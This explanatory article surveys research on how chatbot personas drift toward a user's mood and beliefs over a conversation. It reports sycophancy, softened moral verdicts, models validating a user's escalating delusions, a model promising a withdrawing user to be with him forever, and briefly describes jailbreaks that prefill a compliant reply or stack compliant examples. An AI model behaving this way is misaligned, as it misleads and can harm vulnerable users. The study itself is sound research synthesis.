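# How language model personas drift toward a user's emotional frame

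## What is drift toward a user's emotional frame?

Persona drift is a change during a single conversation in the character that a language model's replies express, meaning its traits, tone and claims about itself. (Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.) Sometimes the replies move closer to the user's emotional frame, which is the user's mood, way of speaking and interpretation of events. For example, a chatbot that at first answers a despairing user calmly can end up writing as if it shared the despair.

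Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I lost my job on Friday and I can't stop going over it." The chatbot replies that this sounds like a hard weekend, asks whether anyone else knows yet, and offers to help plan the coming week. The user then writes in fragments: "nine applications. no replies. what's the point." The chatbot now does the same: "nine and not one reply. that stings. it's early, though." Only the chatbot's tone has changed, since "it's early" is still a judgement that the user doesn't share.

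Then the user writes, "i wake up feeling sick. every day," and the chatbot replies, "every single day. that's unbearable. it's crushing." The emotional intensity changes here, and the reply goes further than the user, who mentioned feeling sick but didn't call it unbearable. Finally the user writes, "nobody will ever hire me again," and the chatbot answers, "no. they won't. there's nothing out there for people like us." Now the belief has changed as well, though the chatbot has no new evidence about the job market. By saying "us", it also counts itself among the unemployed.

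*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case, in which a stand-in for a vulnerable user withdrew further and further from other people during a conversation. The model, Qwen 3 32B, eventually wrote, "I will be with you forever."

### How a chat model produces a reply

Developers first train a network to predict how text continues, using books, news articles, code and web forums. A chat is another text for the network to continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the chat as a transcript with lines for a user and lines for a character called the Assistant, and the network fills in the Assistant's next line. It writes that line one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and predicts each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has just written.

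The model writes each reply from the whole transcript so far, including its own earlier lines. This text is the model's context, and it often opens with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer. The chat doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted, so the job-seeker in the example has not taught the model to despair in any lasting sense, and a fresh chat would start calm. Within the current chat, though, "people like us" is now part of the transcript that the model continues. Many chatbots also have a memory feature, which *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes as distilling past conversations into salient details about the user. Those details carry over to new chats, but they too are text in the context.

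A language model trained only to predict text can continue a transcript in almost any voice. Post-training narrows that range. Developers train the model on many dialogues between a user and the Assistant, adjusting its weights to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. This produces a default character, the Assistant persona. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects and refines a character the model could already simulate, rather than building one from nothing. Lu and colleagues judge that post-training ties the model only loosely to that character.

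### Reading a mood from the network's numbers

Researchers can look for drift by reading a model's replies or by examining its activations, the thousands of numbers the network computes as it processes each token. They can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions tend to correspond to a concept or a trait.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the activations over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed some patterns that also appear in emotionally neutral text, which left a direction for each emotion, such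 as "desperate" or "calm". Lu's team used a similar contrast between whole characters to find the Assistant Axis, a direction that separates the default persona from other roles.

A projection is a single number that measures how far an activation extends along a direction. If the direction has length 1, you calculate the projection by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a network had only two numbers per token, and the direction for "desperate" were (0.6, 0.8). While the model writes its calm opening reply, the activation is (2, 1), and the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. During "people like us", the activation is (3, 4), and the projection is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. An activation of (4, −3) is as large as (3, 4), but its projection is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 because none of it lies along the "desperate" direction.

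A high projection on the "desperate" direction doesn't show whose despair it represents. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions respond to whatever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, and do not by themselves track any one speaker's state over time. The projection will also rise when a model reads and understands a desperate message. They also found no evidence that the Assistant has an emotional state held in persistent neural activity. The model can instead recover a speaker's state from its representations of earlier text.

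### Matching, departure and accumulated drift

"The chatbot took on the user's mood" can describe several patterns, and experiments often measure only one. Matching is how closely a reply follows the emotion or opinion in the user's latest message. Departure is how much a reply differs from the model's default persona, in any direction. Drift accumulates when earlier turns change the replies in ways that the latest message alone would not.

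To illustrate the difference, suppose we score mood from −10 (despair) to +10 (elation), with 0 as the default persona's calm. A user whose mood swings from message to message talks to three chatbots.

| Turn | User | Mirror | Cheerleader | Sinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | +6 | 0 |
| 2 | −7 | −7 | +6 | −2 |
| 3 | −3 | −3 | +6 | −3 |
| 4 | −8 | −8 | +6 | −5 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 | +6 | −6 |

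The mirror matches the user perfectly. Its departure from its default reaches 8 on the fourth turn but ends where it began, because the mirror carries nothing forward from earlier turns. The cheerleader stays 6 points from its default throughout and never moves toward the user. The sinker matches the user poorly on most turns, but its departure grows from 0 to 6, and on the last turn it is gloomier than the user, who has cheered up somewhat by then.

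If the user's mood had worsened steadily, as the job-seeker's did, a model that only mirrors the user's current mood would have become gloomier too, and its scores would have looked just like accumulation. An experimenter can tell the two apart by letting the user's mood recover, or by putting the user's last message to the model in a fresh chat. If "nobody will ever hire me again" gets the same hopeless answer there, the earlier conversation wasn't the cause.

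Lu's team converted each user message into a numerical summary of its meaning and used the summaries to predict where the next reply would fall on the Assistant Axis. The messages accounted for between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. If every sad message pushed the model a step further from its default persona, the messages should predict those moves better. This suggests that the model is mostly responding to the latest message rather than drifting further with each one. The result isn't conclusive, because what a user types depends on what the chatbot wrote before, so the latest message may also reflect the earlier conversation. The axis also measures distance from the default persona, and a reply can move away from that persona without coming any closer to the user's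 mood.

The usual definitions of persona drift don't mention the user's mood. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes drift as progressive divergence from an assigned role, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) as gradual movement away from the personality that the provider specified. This movement can go in different directions. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) prompted three models to be sarcastic or cold. Over the turns, the cold personas grew warmer and the sarcastic ones less adversarial. A comparison with each model's ordinary behaviour showed that they were drifting from their assigned roles back toward their defaults.

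Language models can drift toward the other party in a conversation. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of AI agents talk to each other, mostly in commercial transactions. For some models and settings, agents dropped their own role and mirrored their partner's in up to 70 percent of conversations. But those agents took on a role, and the conversations involved no human and no distress, so the study does not show that models drift toward a user's feelings.

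### Empathy, sycophancy and requested roles

A chatbot that stayed emotionally neutral while its user wept would be a bad listener, so drift has to be distinguished from empathy. Psychologists and philosophers already distinguish empathy from emotional contagion, in which a person panics, for example, because the crowd around them is panicking, and may take the feeling simply as their own. Proper empathy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry, requires telling oneself apart from the other person and being aware that one is resonating with their feelings. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, separates both from compassion, which is concern for someone who suffers and a wish to help, without feeling the same emotion. Singer notes that when people don't clearly distinguish themselves from the other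 person, the other's suffering becomes their own burden, and they often want to withdraw.

These definitions concern feelings, but we can apply the distinction to a chatbot without deciding whether it has any, by looking at whose feeling a reply expresses. A chatbot that says "That sounds like a hard weekend" recognises the user's distress, while one that says "There's nothing out there for people like us" speaks as if it shared the distress. Empathy in a chatbot therefore means recognising a feeling without adopting it, which is closer to Singer's compassion than to empathy in the strict psychological sense.

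Sycophancy is harder to separate from drift. It means agreeing with or flattering a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to emotion. Cognitive sycophancy is uncritical agreement with a user's interpretation, as when a user says "I failed this exam, so my whole future is ruined" and the chatbot agrees that it could be. Affective sycophancy is uncritical mirroring or reinforcement of an emotional state, such as telling a furious user that anyone would be just as angry. By these definitions, the job-seeker's chatbot showed affective sycophancy when it wrote "unbearable" and cognitive sycophancy when it wrote "they won't".

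Sycophancy differs from drift mainly in that it can appear in a single reply, even the first, whereas drift is a change across turns. Du and colleagues complain that most research on sycophancy looks at isolated replies. A model can also become more sycophantic without absorbing a particular user's outlook. When Jain and colleagues placed artificial conversations before a request for personal advice, Llama 4 Scout became about 15 percent more prone to overly agreeable answers, even though the context contained no real user's frame for it to pick up.

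This is easiest to measure when there is an answer key. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model echoes a false claim after showing, under a neutral prompt, that it knows the right answer. There is no answer key for whether a job hunt is hopeless. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) discusses an earlier framework for such cases, which counts emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing as two forms of sycophancy. It objects that nobody had checked whether people perceive the two as separate. That framework might score even "that stings" as sycophantic, but it seems a mistake to call it drift for that reason, because the same reply went on to disagree with the user.

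Finally, sometimes the user has asked for the change. In the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who wants the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which implicitly overrides the default against swearing. The swearing departs from the default persona, but the user requested it. The Model Spec also allows contextual cues to override some defaults, so one could even defend the lower-case fragments as a style the job-seeker had implicitly requested, though it would be a stretch to defend "they won't" that way. Anthropic's guidance on Claude's character similarly allows the model's tone to adapt to the setting, while its values and core identity should stay stable, including in difficult emotional conversations.

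A user can try to tell a performance from drift by asking the chatbot directly, outside the performance, whether the job market is really closed. A chatbot playing a requested part should drop the part and answer. But this check can miss real drift, because the question itself may bring the chatbot back to its Assistant persona. Lu's team found that practical questions are among the messages that keep a model in that persona.

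## Do chatbots take on their users' moods and beliefs?

### Emotions in companion chats

One would most expect a chatbot to take on its user's mood in apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which some people use for company. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30,000 conversations with companion chatbots, which users had posted on Reddit as screenshots in 2022 and 2023. They extracted the text with a vision model, which was right about 90 percent of the time, and scored each message with an emotion classifier, a version of the small language model RoBERTa trained on Reddit comments with emotion labels. The classifier gives each message a score between 0 and 1 for each emotion, and the team used those for joy, love, optimism, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise.

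They then paired each user message with the chatbot's next reply. The main emotions in the message and the reply went together much more often than chance would explain, with a chi-squared statistic of about 15,900. But chi-squared grows with the amount of data, so in a collection of over 216,000 messages, even a weak association would produce a large value.

The regression slopes are more useful because they measure how much a reply changes when the user's message changes. The slope was 0.333 for joy, 0.308 for love, 0.191 for optimism, 0.166 for sadness, 0.118 for disgust, 0.113 for anger and 0.089 for fear. Chu and colleagues give the range as 0.089 to 0.333, although they also list surprise at 0.068. If one user's message scores 0.1 for sadness and another's scores 0.7, we would expect the replies' sadness scores to differ by only about 0.1.

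The slopes don't support Chu and colleagues' conclusion that the chatbots "amplify" their users' emotions. Amplification would make a difference between two messages larger in the replies, giving a slope above 1. Even for joy, the difference shrinks by two thirds. Errors in the classifier's scores tend to flatten slopes like these, so the real link is probably stronger than measured, but it would have to be three times as strong for joy and six times as strong for sadness for the slopes to reach 1.

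A slope also doesn't show the average level of each emotion. On average, the chatbots expressed more joy, optimism and sadness than their users, and less anger and disgust. A chatbot that expresses extra joy whatever the user feels is more like the cheerleader in the earlier table, who scored +6 on every turn, and isn't amplifying the user's mood.

Chu's team also looked at emotional spikes. In each conversation, they found the first user message that scored above 0.5 for some emotion and compared the chatbot's reply with the chatbots' usual level of that emotion. The replies scored higher than usual for all eight emotions, which Chu and colleagues describe as a tendency toward escalation. But a reply can be angrier than usual and still much calmer than the user. The job-seeker's chatbot did escalate when it turned "feeling sick" into "unbearable", but finding that pattern in the screenshots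 would require comparing each reply with the message it answered.

In the companion chats, the emotions of users and chatbots partly matched. Their emotional paths were more alike within the same conversation than when users and chatbots were paired at random. Users were the first to reach a spike for seven of the eight emotions, which gives some reason to think the chatbots were following them.

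The sample makes it hard to generalise from this. People tend to post conversations that are funny, shocking or touching. Many of the chats were role-play, in which the chatbot narrated its own blushes and smiles, so an angry reply may have fit the scene. The conversations were also short, with a median of five messages and an average of about three chatbot replies, so a mood had little time to build up. The models behind these apps in 2022 and 2023 were also far less capable than current ones.

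General-purpose assistants may behave differently. Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly*, varied the tone of prompts to GPT-4 and classified the answers as negative, neutral or positive. About 14 percent of the answers to negative prompts were negative, 58 percent were neutral and 28 percent were positive. Neutral and positive prompts got negative answers 10 to 16 percent of the time, so a negative tone made almost no difference to how often GPT-4 answered negatively.

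The two studies may disagree partly because they measured emotion differently. Neither classifier can distinguish empathy from shared sadness. One that detects sadness would label "I'm so sorry, that must be heartbreaking" as sad, while one that rates overall tone may label a longer reply positive if it opens this way and ends with encouragement.

### Verdicts on a distressed user

A user's mood could change what a chatbot tells them even if its tone stays calm. This seems to happen little when a question has one right answer. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put short emotional sentences, such as "I feel like crying over this mess," in front of questions from six standard tests. On school maths problems, DeepSeek's accuracy was 94.97 percent without an emotional sentence and between 94.6 and 95.4 percent with one. The effects varied more on questions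 about social situations, but no emotion consistently helped or hurt.

Those users didn't express an opinion of their own, so the model had nothing to agree with. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, in which the user describes something they did and the model has to decide whether to criticise it. They took 200 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users answer YTA ("you're the asshole") or NTA ("not the asshole"), and Li's team used the same two labels for the models' answers.

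The researchers first asked each model to comment on "the narrator's actions", so that it would be judging a stranger. They worded the request five ways and took the majority verdict. Then they sent the same post with no instructions, as if the user had written it. GPT-4.1 acted as an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's replies against written criteria. It labeled a reply YTA if the reply suggested that the user had done something wrong, and NTA if it didn't.

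One post came from a juror who recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the other jurors to convict. When a model judged the juror as a third party, its reply described this as highly unethical. When the juror was the user, the reply was only that it might have been better to disclose the connection. When the model also had a note that the user had been feeling sad, the reply described it as "understandable that you might feel a sense of satisfaction."

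Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strictest of the seven models when judging a stranger, giving YTA ("you're the asshole") verdicts on 188 of the 200 posts (94 percent). When the same posts came from the user, it dropped the criticism in 27.7 percent of those 188 cases. That was the lowest rate of any model, and Llama 3.3 had the highest, at 46.3 percent. The models were more lenient just because they were talking to the person they were judging, even though these users had said nothing about their mood.

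Li's team then told the models how the user had been feeling, either in a system prompt or in the chat. In the chat version, the user wrote a line like "I've been feeling sad lately," and the model replied before the user sent the post. When users said in the chat that they were distressed, Claude's rate of dropped criticism rose by 16.0 percentage points, from 27.7 to almost 44 percent, or about 30 more users. The same information in the system prompt had a much smaller effect on Claude, but it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate by 17 to 25 points, depending on the mood.

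Averaged over the seven models, loneliness in the system prompt raised the rate by 12.9 points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. The softer verdicts for lonely and joyful users count against the idea that the model is absorbing the user's distress. Much of the effect may instead come from having any personal information about the user in the prompt. The experiment can't rule this out because its baseline contained no personal remark. A useful control would include a user who says, "I've been cooking a lot lately."

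With only two labels, a reply that avoids the question of blame also counts as NTA, just like one that defends the user. Li and colleagues have better evidence from 400 posts on another forum, for unpopular opinions, where the LLM judge could also label a reply as partly agreeing or taking no position. Under negative moods, the models mostly stopped taking a position. Anger raised the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that turned into no position by 63 percentage points. Replies that had partly agreed with the user generally became less likely to turn into full agreement. The models told users that their feelings were valid, rephrased the opinion, or discussed only the least controversial part of the post.

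For the job-seeker, this would mean a chatbot that answers "nobody will ever hire me again" with only "that sounds exhausting". The chatbot would be withholding its judgement, which is bad if the judgement would have helped, but it wouldn't have adopted the user's belief.

The replies didn't simply copy the users' emotions either. Li's team found that telling a model the user was in any of the seven moods made its replies more emotionally supportive, in all 49 combinations of model and mood. Comforting a distressed user who has written an angry post is different from getting angry with them. In 46 of the 49 combinations, the emotions in the reply also moved further from those in the post. This comparison used only the post, so a reply could still have moved closer to the mood the user had mentioned beforehand.

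### Two weeks of real conversations

The user in Li's experiment offers one sentence about their mood, but real users give a chatbot much more context. Jain and colleagues had found that even artificial conversations could make a model more agreeable, and they also collected real ones. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a language model. Each student had one long conversation, with an average of 90 queries. Jain's team then gave these conversations to several models as context and asked them new questions.

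Jain's team measured two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear about themselves. To test it, the team wrote ten requests for advice based on "Am I the Asshole" posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a question like "Was I wrong?", and the team counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Perspective sycophancy is reflecting the user's view of the world. To test this, the team had the models explain a possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own politics.

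Agreement rose for most models, but how much it rose depended heavily on how the model received the information. The increases below are in percentage points over answers given without context.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
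| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The memory profile contains less information than the conversation it summarises, but it had a far larger effect on three of the models. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because the profile came with a prompt telling the model to personalise its answers. A model might well treat that as an instruction to be nice.

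Jain's team also asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to describe each student's personality, and the students rated the descriptions for accuracy. The models weren't significantly more agreeable toward students who rated their descriptions as more accurate, which is another reason to doubt that the models were absorbing the outlook of particular users.

Adding the conversation didn't, by itself, bring the explanations significantly closer to the students' political views. But on a four-point scale, students rated the explanations about a quarter to half a point closer to their views when they considered the model's guess about their politics very accurate than when the model couldn't guess. This is the study's clearest sign of a model reflecting a particular person's outlook, though the effect is modest and Jain's team tested only two models.

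The effect also isn't emotional. The students mostly asked about coursework, code and everyday practical matters, and Jain and colleagues didn't measure whether the models picked up their tone or mood. They compared a long history with no history and didn't test the models at intervals, such as after 10, 30 and 90 queries. The change could therefore have happened at the first query that revealed the student's politics.

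### What argument does to a model's beliefs

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context with text, and then asked the same question again. They measured stated beliefs by having the model choose between two opposing statements. They measured behaviour by giving it a job and a set of tools, where each choice implied a position. For example, a model might say that it supports veganism but then book a steakhouse.

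In the conversational tasks, two language models either debated a moral dilemma or a risky request, or one spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other. GPT-5 reversed its stated belief in 54.7 percent of cases after a debate, and in 72.7 percent when its partner used factual arguments to persuade it. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 24.9 and 27.2 percent.

These rates are high partly because, for the risky requests, Geng's team chose cases where one model would comply and the other would refuse. A reversal can also be reasonable. Claude often refused the risky requests, and Geng and colleagues note that it tended to convince its partner that the requests might be harmful. If GPT-5 became more cautious because it heard a good argument for caution, we would want it to change its mind.

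One of the persuasion techniques was empathy, in which the partner encouraged the model to see things from someone else's perspective. This technique is the closest to how an emotional user might persuade a model. GPT-5 reversed its belief in 65.7 percent of these cases, somewhat less often than with factual arguments, and Claude did so in 29.3 percent, slightly more often than with factual arguments.

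Geng's team also varied the length of the persuasion, from two rounds to ten. Stated beliefs shifted early and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. Someone who checks for drift by asking the model what it thinks might therefore see stable answers after a few rounds, even though the model's choices are still changing.

Models can also change their answers when nobody is arguing with them. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2 percent of survey questions about issues such as gun control and abortion, and the models tested generally moved toward the politics of the text. To check whether specific passages were responsible, Geng and colleagues took a set of conservative texts and hid the 200 sentences most relevant to each question. Grok 4 still shifted in 90 percent of cases, the same rate as with the full text.

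They conclude that the framing of a text matters more than the information in it. That would be important here, because a user's emotional frame is also spread across everything they write. But Grok 4 also shifted in 90 percent of cases when it read only the 200 relevant sentences. Apparently either part was enough, so the experiment doesn't show that framing matters more. Grok 4 was also the most easily influenced of the six models in the reading task, and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted far less on the same texts.

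### Thirty days of growing delusion

Unlike these experiments, *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) follows a user whose state of mind gets worse. It uses a script of 30 daily messages from a stressed and isolated man who gradually becomes psychotic. On the first day he asks whether companies might be tracking his data. By day 12 he suspects that algorithms have shaped his coworkers' opinions, and by day 19 he takes other people's denials as possible evidence of manipulation. On day 21 he asks the chatbot whether it is different from other algorithms, and in the last message he asks it to be his ally.

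Sterna's team sent this script to 15 models in November and December 2025, keeping the user's messages the same whatever the models replied. Four psychology students rated every reply on a scale from 1 to 4. At stage 1, labeled naive engagement, the model treats the messages as ordinary questions about technology. At stage 3 it begins to describe the user's experience in clinical terms, and at stage 4 it consistently explains the experience mainly in those terms. The students also rated what kind of help the model offered, and a separate coder marked every reply that told the user to use the chatbot less or not at all.

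Sterna and colleagues describe four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Models | First clinical framing | Days on which the model advised stepping away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature medicalization and disengagement | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Recognition without safeguarding | GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.1 Thinking | Days 7 and 14 | 0 |
| Delayed and unstable recognition | Claude Opus 3, Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Days 21 to 26 | 0 to 9 |
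| Delusion co-construction | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | 0 |

The other two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are in none of the four. They reached a clinical framing on days 5 and 6, settled into it by day 10, and advised the user to step away on most days after that. They seem to have performed best, though they reached that framing only two or three days after the "premature" Haiku 4.5. When Haiku changed its framing on day 3, the user had just said that he was losing sleep over the thought of being watched through his devices.

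Eleven of the 15 models therefore moved away from the user's interpretation as he became more deluded. A longer conversation gives a model more evidence that something is wrong, and most of these models eventually used it.

The four that never did are harder to interpret than the name "delusion co-construction" suggests. The scale measures whether a model recognised a mental health problem, not directly whether it agreed with the delusion. A reply that explained, in purely technical terms, why algorithms can't control the user's family could also be scored at stage 1. Sterna and colleagues count a refusal to challenge the beliefs as implicit co-construction. That is fair as a safety concern, but a model can fail to challenge a belief without adopting it.

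These four models did change in other ways over the 30 days, giving less factual information and more psychological interpretation and emotional support. The increase in emotional support is less certain because the students often disagreed about what counted. The models seem to have responded to the user's deterioration with more companionship, without ever telling him that he might be ill.

Sterna's team also calculated a score they call entrainment. They measured how similar in meaning each reply was to that day's message, and subtracted its average similarity to the messages from all the other days. A high score means the reply sticks closely to what the user has just written. The four models that stayed at stage 1 had the highest average scores, from 0.21 to 0.25, and the three Claude 4.5 models had the lowest, from 0.05 to 0.14. The two GPT-5.1 models scored about as high as those at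 stage 1, even though they had recognised the problem. The score barely reflects disagreement, because "the algorithms are controlling them" and "the algorithms are not controlling them" are very similar sentences. It may therefore show little more than which models stayed on the user's topic.

Because the script gets more alarming every day, the latest message alone could also explain these changes. This is plausible because the six late models first used a clinical framing between days 21 and 26, just as the user began to talk about the chatbot itself, and Claude Opus 4.1 switched abruptly on day 21. Their replies had started to become more psychological in the days before, but so had the user's messages. Sending the day 21 message in a fresh chat would have helped show whether the earlier conversation mattered. Since each model went through the script only once, some of the differences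 between models could be due to chance.

### Matching and change over turns

The companion chats and Bardol's prompts give conflicting evidence about matching. Li's experiment shows that one remark about a mood can soften the next verdict, and Jain's shows that a history of conversations can too, but neither tracks change from turn to turn. Geng and Sterna do follow models over time, but Geng's conversation partner was another model trying to win an argument, and the user's messages in Sterna's study became more extreme along the way.

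Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Psychosis* that delusion-related language increased during long conversations with AI, as the models built on what users had already said. The increase shrank or reversed when the models received a running score of how delusional the language had become.

To separate matching from accumulation, researchers have to estimate both in the same conversations. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) did this with 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model marked the messages that endorsed a delusion, which made up 15.3 percent of the users' messages and 28.6 percent of the chatbots'. The team then fitted a statistical model in which each marked message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades over time.

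The users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbots, with a half-life of 0.46 chatbot turns, so about a fifth of it remained after one turn and a twentieth after two. The chatbots' own earlier messages had a weaker immediate effect, but that effect had a half-life of 2.52 turns, so about three quarters remained after one turn and a quarter after five. Because these effects overlapped and added up, the chatbots' influence on themselves was the largest of all on average.

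In the terms of the earlier table, these chatbots were partly mirrors and partly sinkers. They responded strongly to the latest message, and then their own replies kept the delusion going. The sample is extreme because most of the logs came through a support group for people who feel chatbots have harmed them. The analysis also uses the order of messages, not an experiment. If a user and a chatbot spend an hour on the same delusion, the chatbot will probably endorse it several times, and its earlier endorsements will predict the later ones even if they didn't cause them.

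## Why would a text predictor come to sound like its user?

In the chat logs that Mehta's team analysed, a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to endorse it again over the next few turns. A network trained to continue text might well behave like this, because what a speaker has already written is often the best clue to what they will write next. A character who has just written "people like us" about the unemployed will probably keep writing as one of them.

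Since 2022, several writers have used this idea to explain what chatbots are. They largely agree on how a conversation can change the character a network writes, but they disagree on whether there is more to a chatbot than that character.

### From simulators to personas

In a 2022 essay on simulators, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a network like GPT-3 is better understood as a simulator than as an agent with goals of its own, and compared it to the laws of physics, which carry any situation forward. The characters in the text it produces, called simulacra, can have goals, moods and false beliefs. The network only continues the text, and its training rewarded realistic continuations whether or not they were true. If people in the training text usually responded to despair with more despair, a good simulator would do the same.

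Because the network also continues its own earlier lines, the opening prompt doesn't fix the character for the rest of the conversation. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a developer's prompt as a brief sketch of the character, which the conversation then extends or overwrites. A user can therefore lead the chatbot into a different part without meaning to. These parts come from the training text. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot professed love for a user in early 2023, it was playing a stock character from many novels and screenplays, and the friend who commiserates over a lost job is another.

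Shanahan and colleagues describe the chatbot as a superposition of characters, meaning a probability distribution over them, rather than a single part that the network picks and sticks to. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot claims to have thought of an object and the user tries to guess it. The transcript doesn't record an object, so the chatbot just gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, many characters fit the first few lines of a conversation, and each new line makes some of them less plausible. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents the distribution explicitly.

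They also mention that a chatbot with a hidden scratchpad would be an exception, because it could write the object down at the start. Many current chatbots reason in text before they answer, so they could in principle commit to a character the same way.

In *the void*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argues that the Assistant began as a vague character. On this account, developers chose a few of its qualities, sometimes without much thought, and the models filled in the rest, partly from what people had written about AI. This could matter for drift because being "helpful" doesn't settle how the Assistant should sound when a user has lost their job. If nothing in training settles it either, the Assistant's tone will probably depend on the conversation.

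Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to post-training. Before post-training, the network can support many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example then acts as evidence, making characters who would have given the desired reply more probable and others less so. This narrows the range of possible Assistants, but the text of a conversation can shift that range again.

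Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from training experiments with strange side effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to express a desire to harm humans. Marks and colleagues explain this by noting that a malicious person is one kind of person who would slip security holes into someone else's program. The side effect went away when the training prompts asked for insecure code, since doing what a user asks is no sign of malice. By the same logic, a chatbot that plays a despairing character on request should return to its default persona more readily than one that has slid into despair unasked.

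Such explanations are easy to fit to results after the fact. Careless programmers write plenty of insecure code, so the persona account could also have explained the result if the model had merely become sloppier. We need a more exact version of the account to get predictions that could fail.

### How replies become evidence

The accounts share the idea that the next reply is a mixture over the characters who might be speaking:

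P(reply | context) = Σ P(character | context) × P(reply | character, context)

The bar means "given", and Σ means that we add up the products for all the characters. A character's share of the mixture depends on how probable it was before the conversation and on how well it explains the text so far:

P(character | context) ∝ P(character) × P(context | character)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", because we still have to rescale the shares so that they add up to 1.

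Suppose only two characters are possible, a steady assistant and a kindred spirit who shares the user's outlook. The kindred spirit starts with a share of 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. It is three times as likely as the assistant to write a reply that echoes the user's despair, so each such reply triples those odds. After one, the odds are 3 to 19, a share of 14 percent. The share rises to 32, 59, 81 and 93 percent after two, three, four and five. Each reply is equally strong evidence, but the third raises the share by 27 points and the fifth by only 12.

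The chatbot's own replies are evidence of its character because they are that character's lines. This is true even though the network wrote them, perhaps after an unlucky random choice between two words. People already exploit this. According to Marks and colleagues, a common way to get a chatbot to answer a harmful request is to write the start of its reply, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help you". The most consistent way to continue is then to help. Another way is to fill the context with examples of the Assistant complying with such requests, which they describe as overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

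Models aren't always this consistent. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered "no", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong tendency to answer "no" to such questions, which the network failed to reconcile with a knowledgeable character.

The kindred-spirit example also assumes that the chatbot keeps echoing the user, and this assumption does a lot of the work. Suppose the kindred spirit echoes the user 60 percent of the time and the assistant 20 percent. With the kindred spirit at a 5 percent share, the mixture produces an echo 22 percent of the time. An echo raises the share to 13.6 percent, but a steady reply, which is much more common, lowers it to 2.6 percent. On average, the share stays exactly where it was:

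0.22 × 13.6 + 0.78 × 2.6 ≈ 5

When any predictor updates correctly on replies drawn from its own mixture of characters, those replies make it settle on one character, but on average they don't push it toward the user. It would echo the user five times in a row in only about one conversation in 240.

So something else must cause the drift, and the user's messages are the obvious candidate. They are also part of the context, and people write differently to a friend than to a help desk. If each of the job-seeker's messages were twice as likely in a conversation with a kindred spirit, five of them would raise the kindred spirit's share from 5 to 63 percent, even without counting the chatbot's replies. Those replies could then keep the share high after the user had cheered up.

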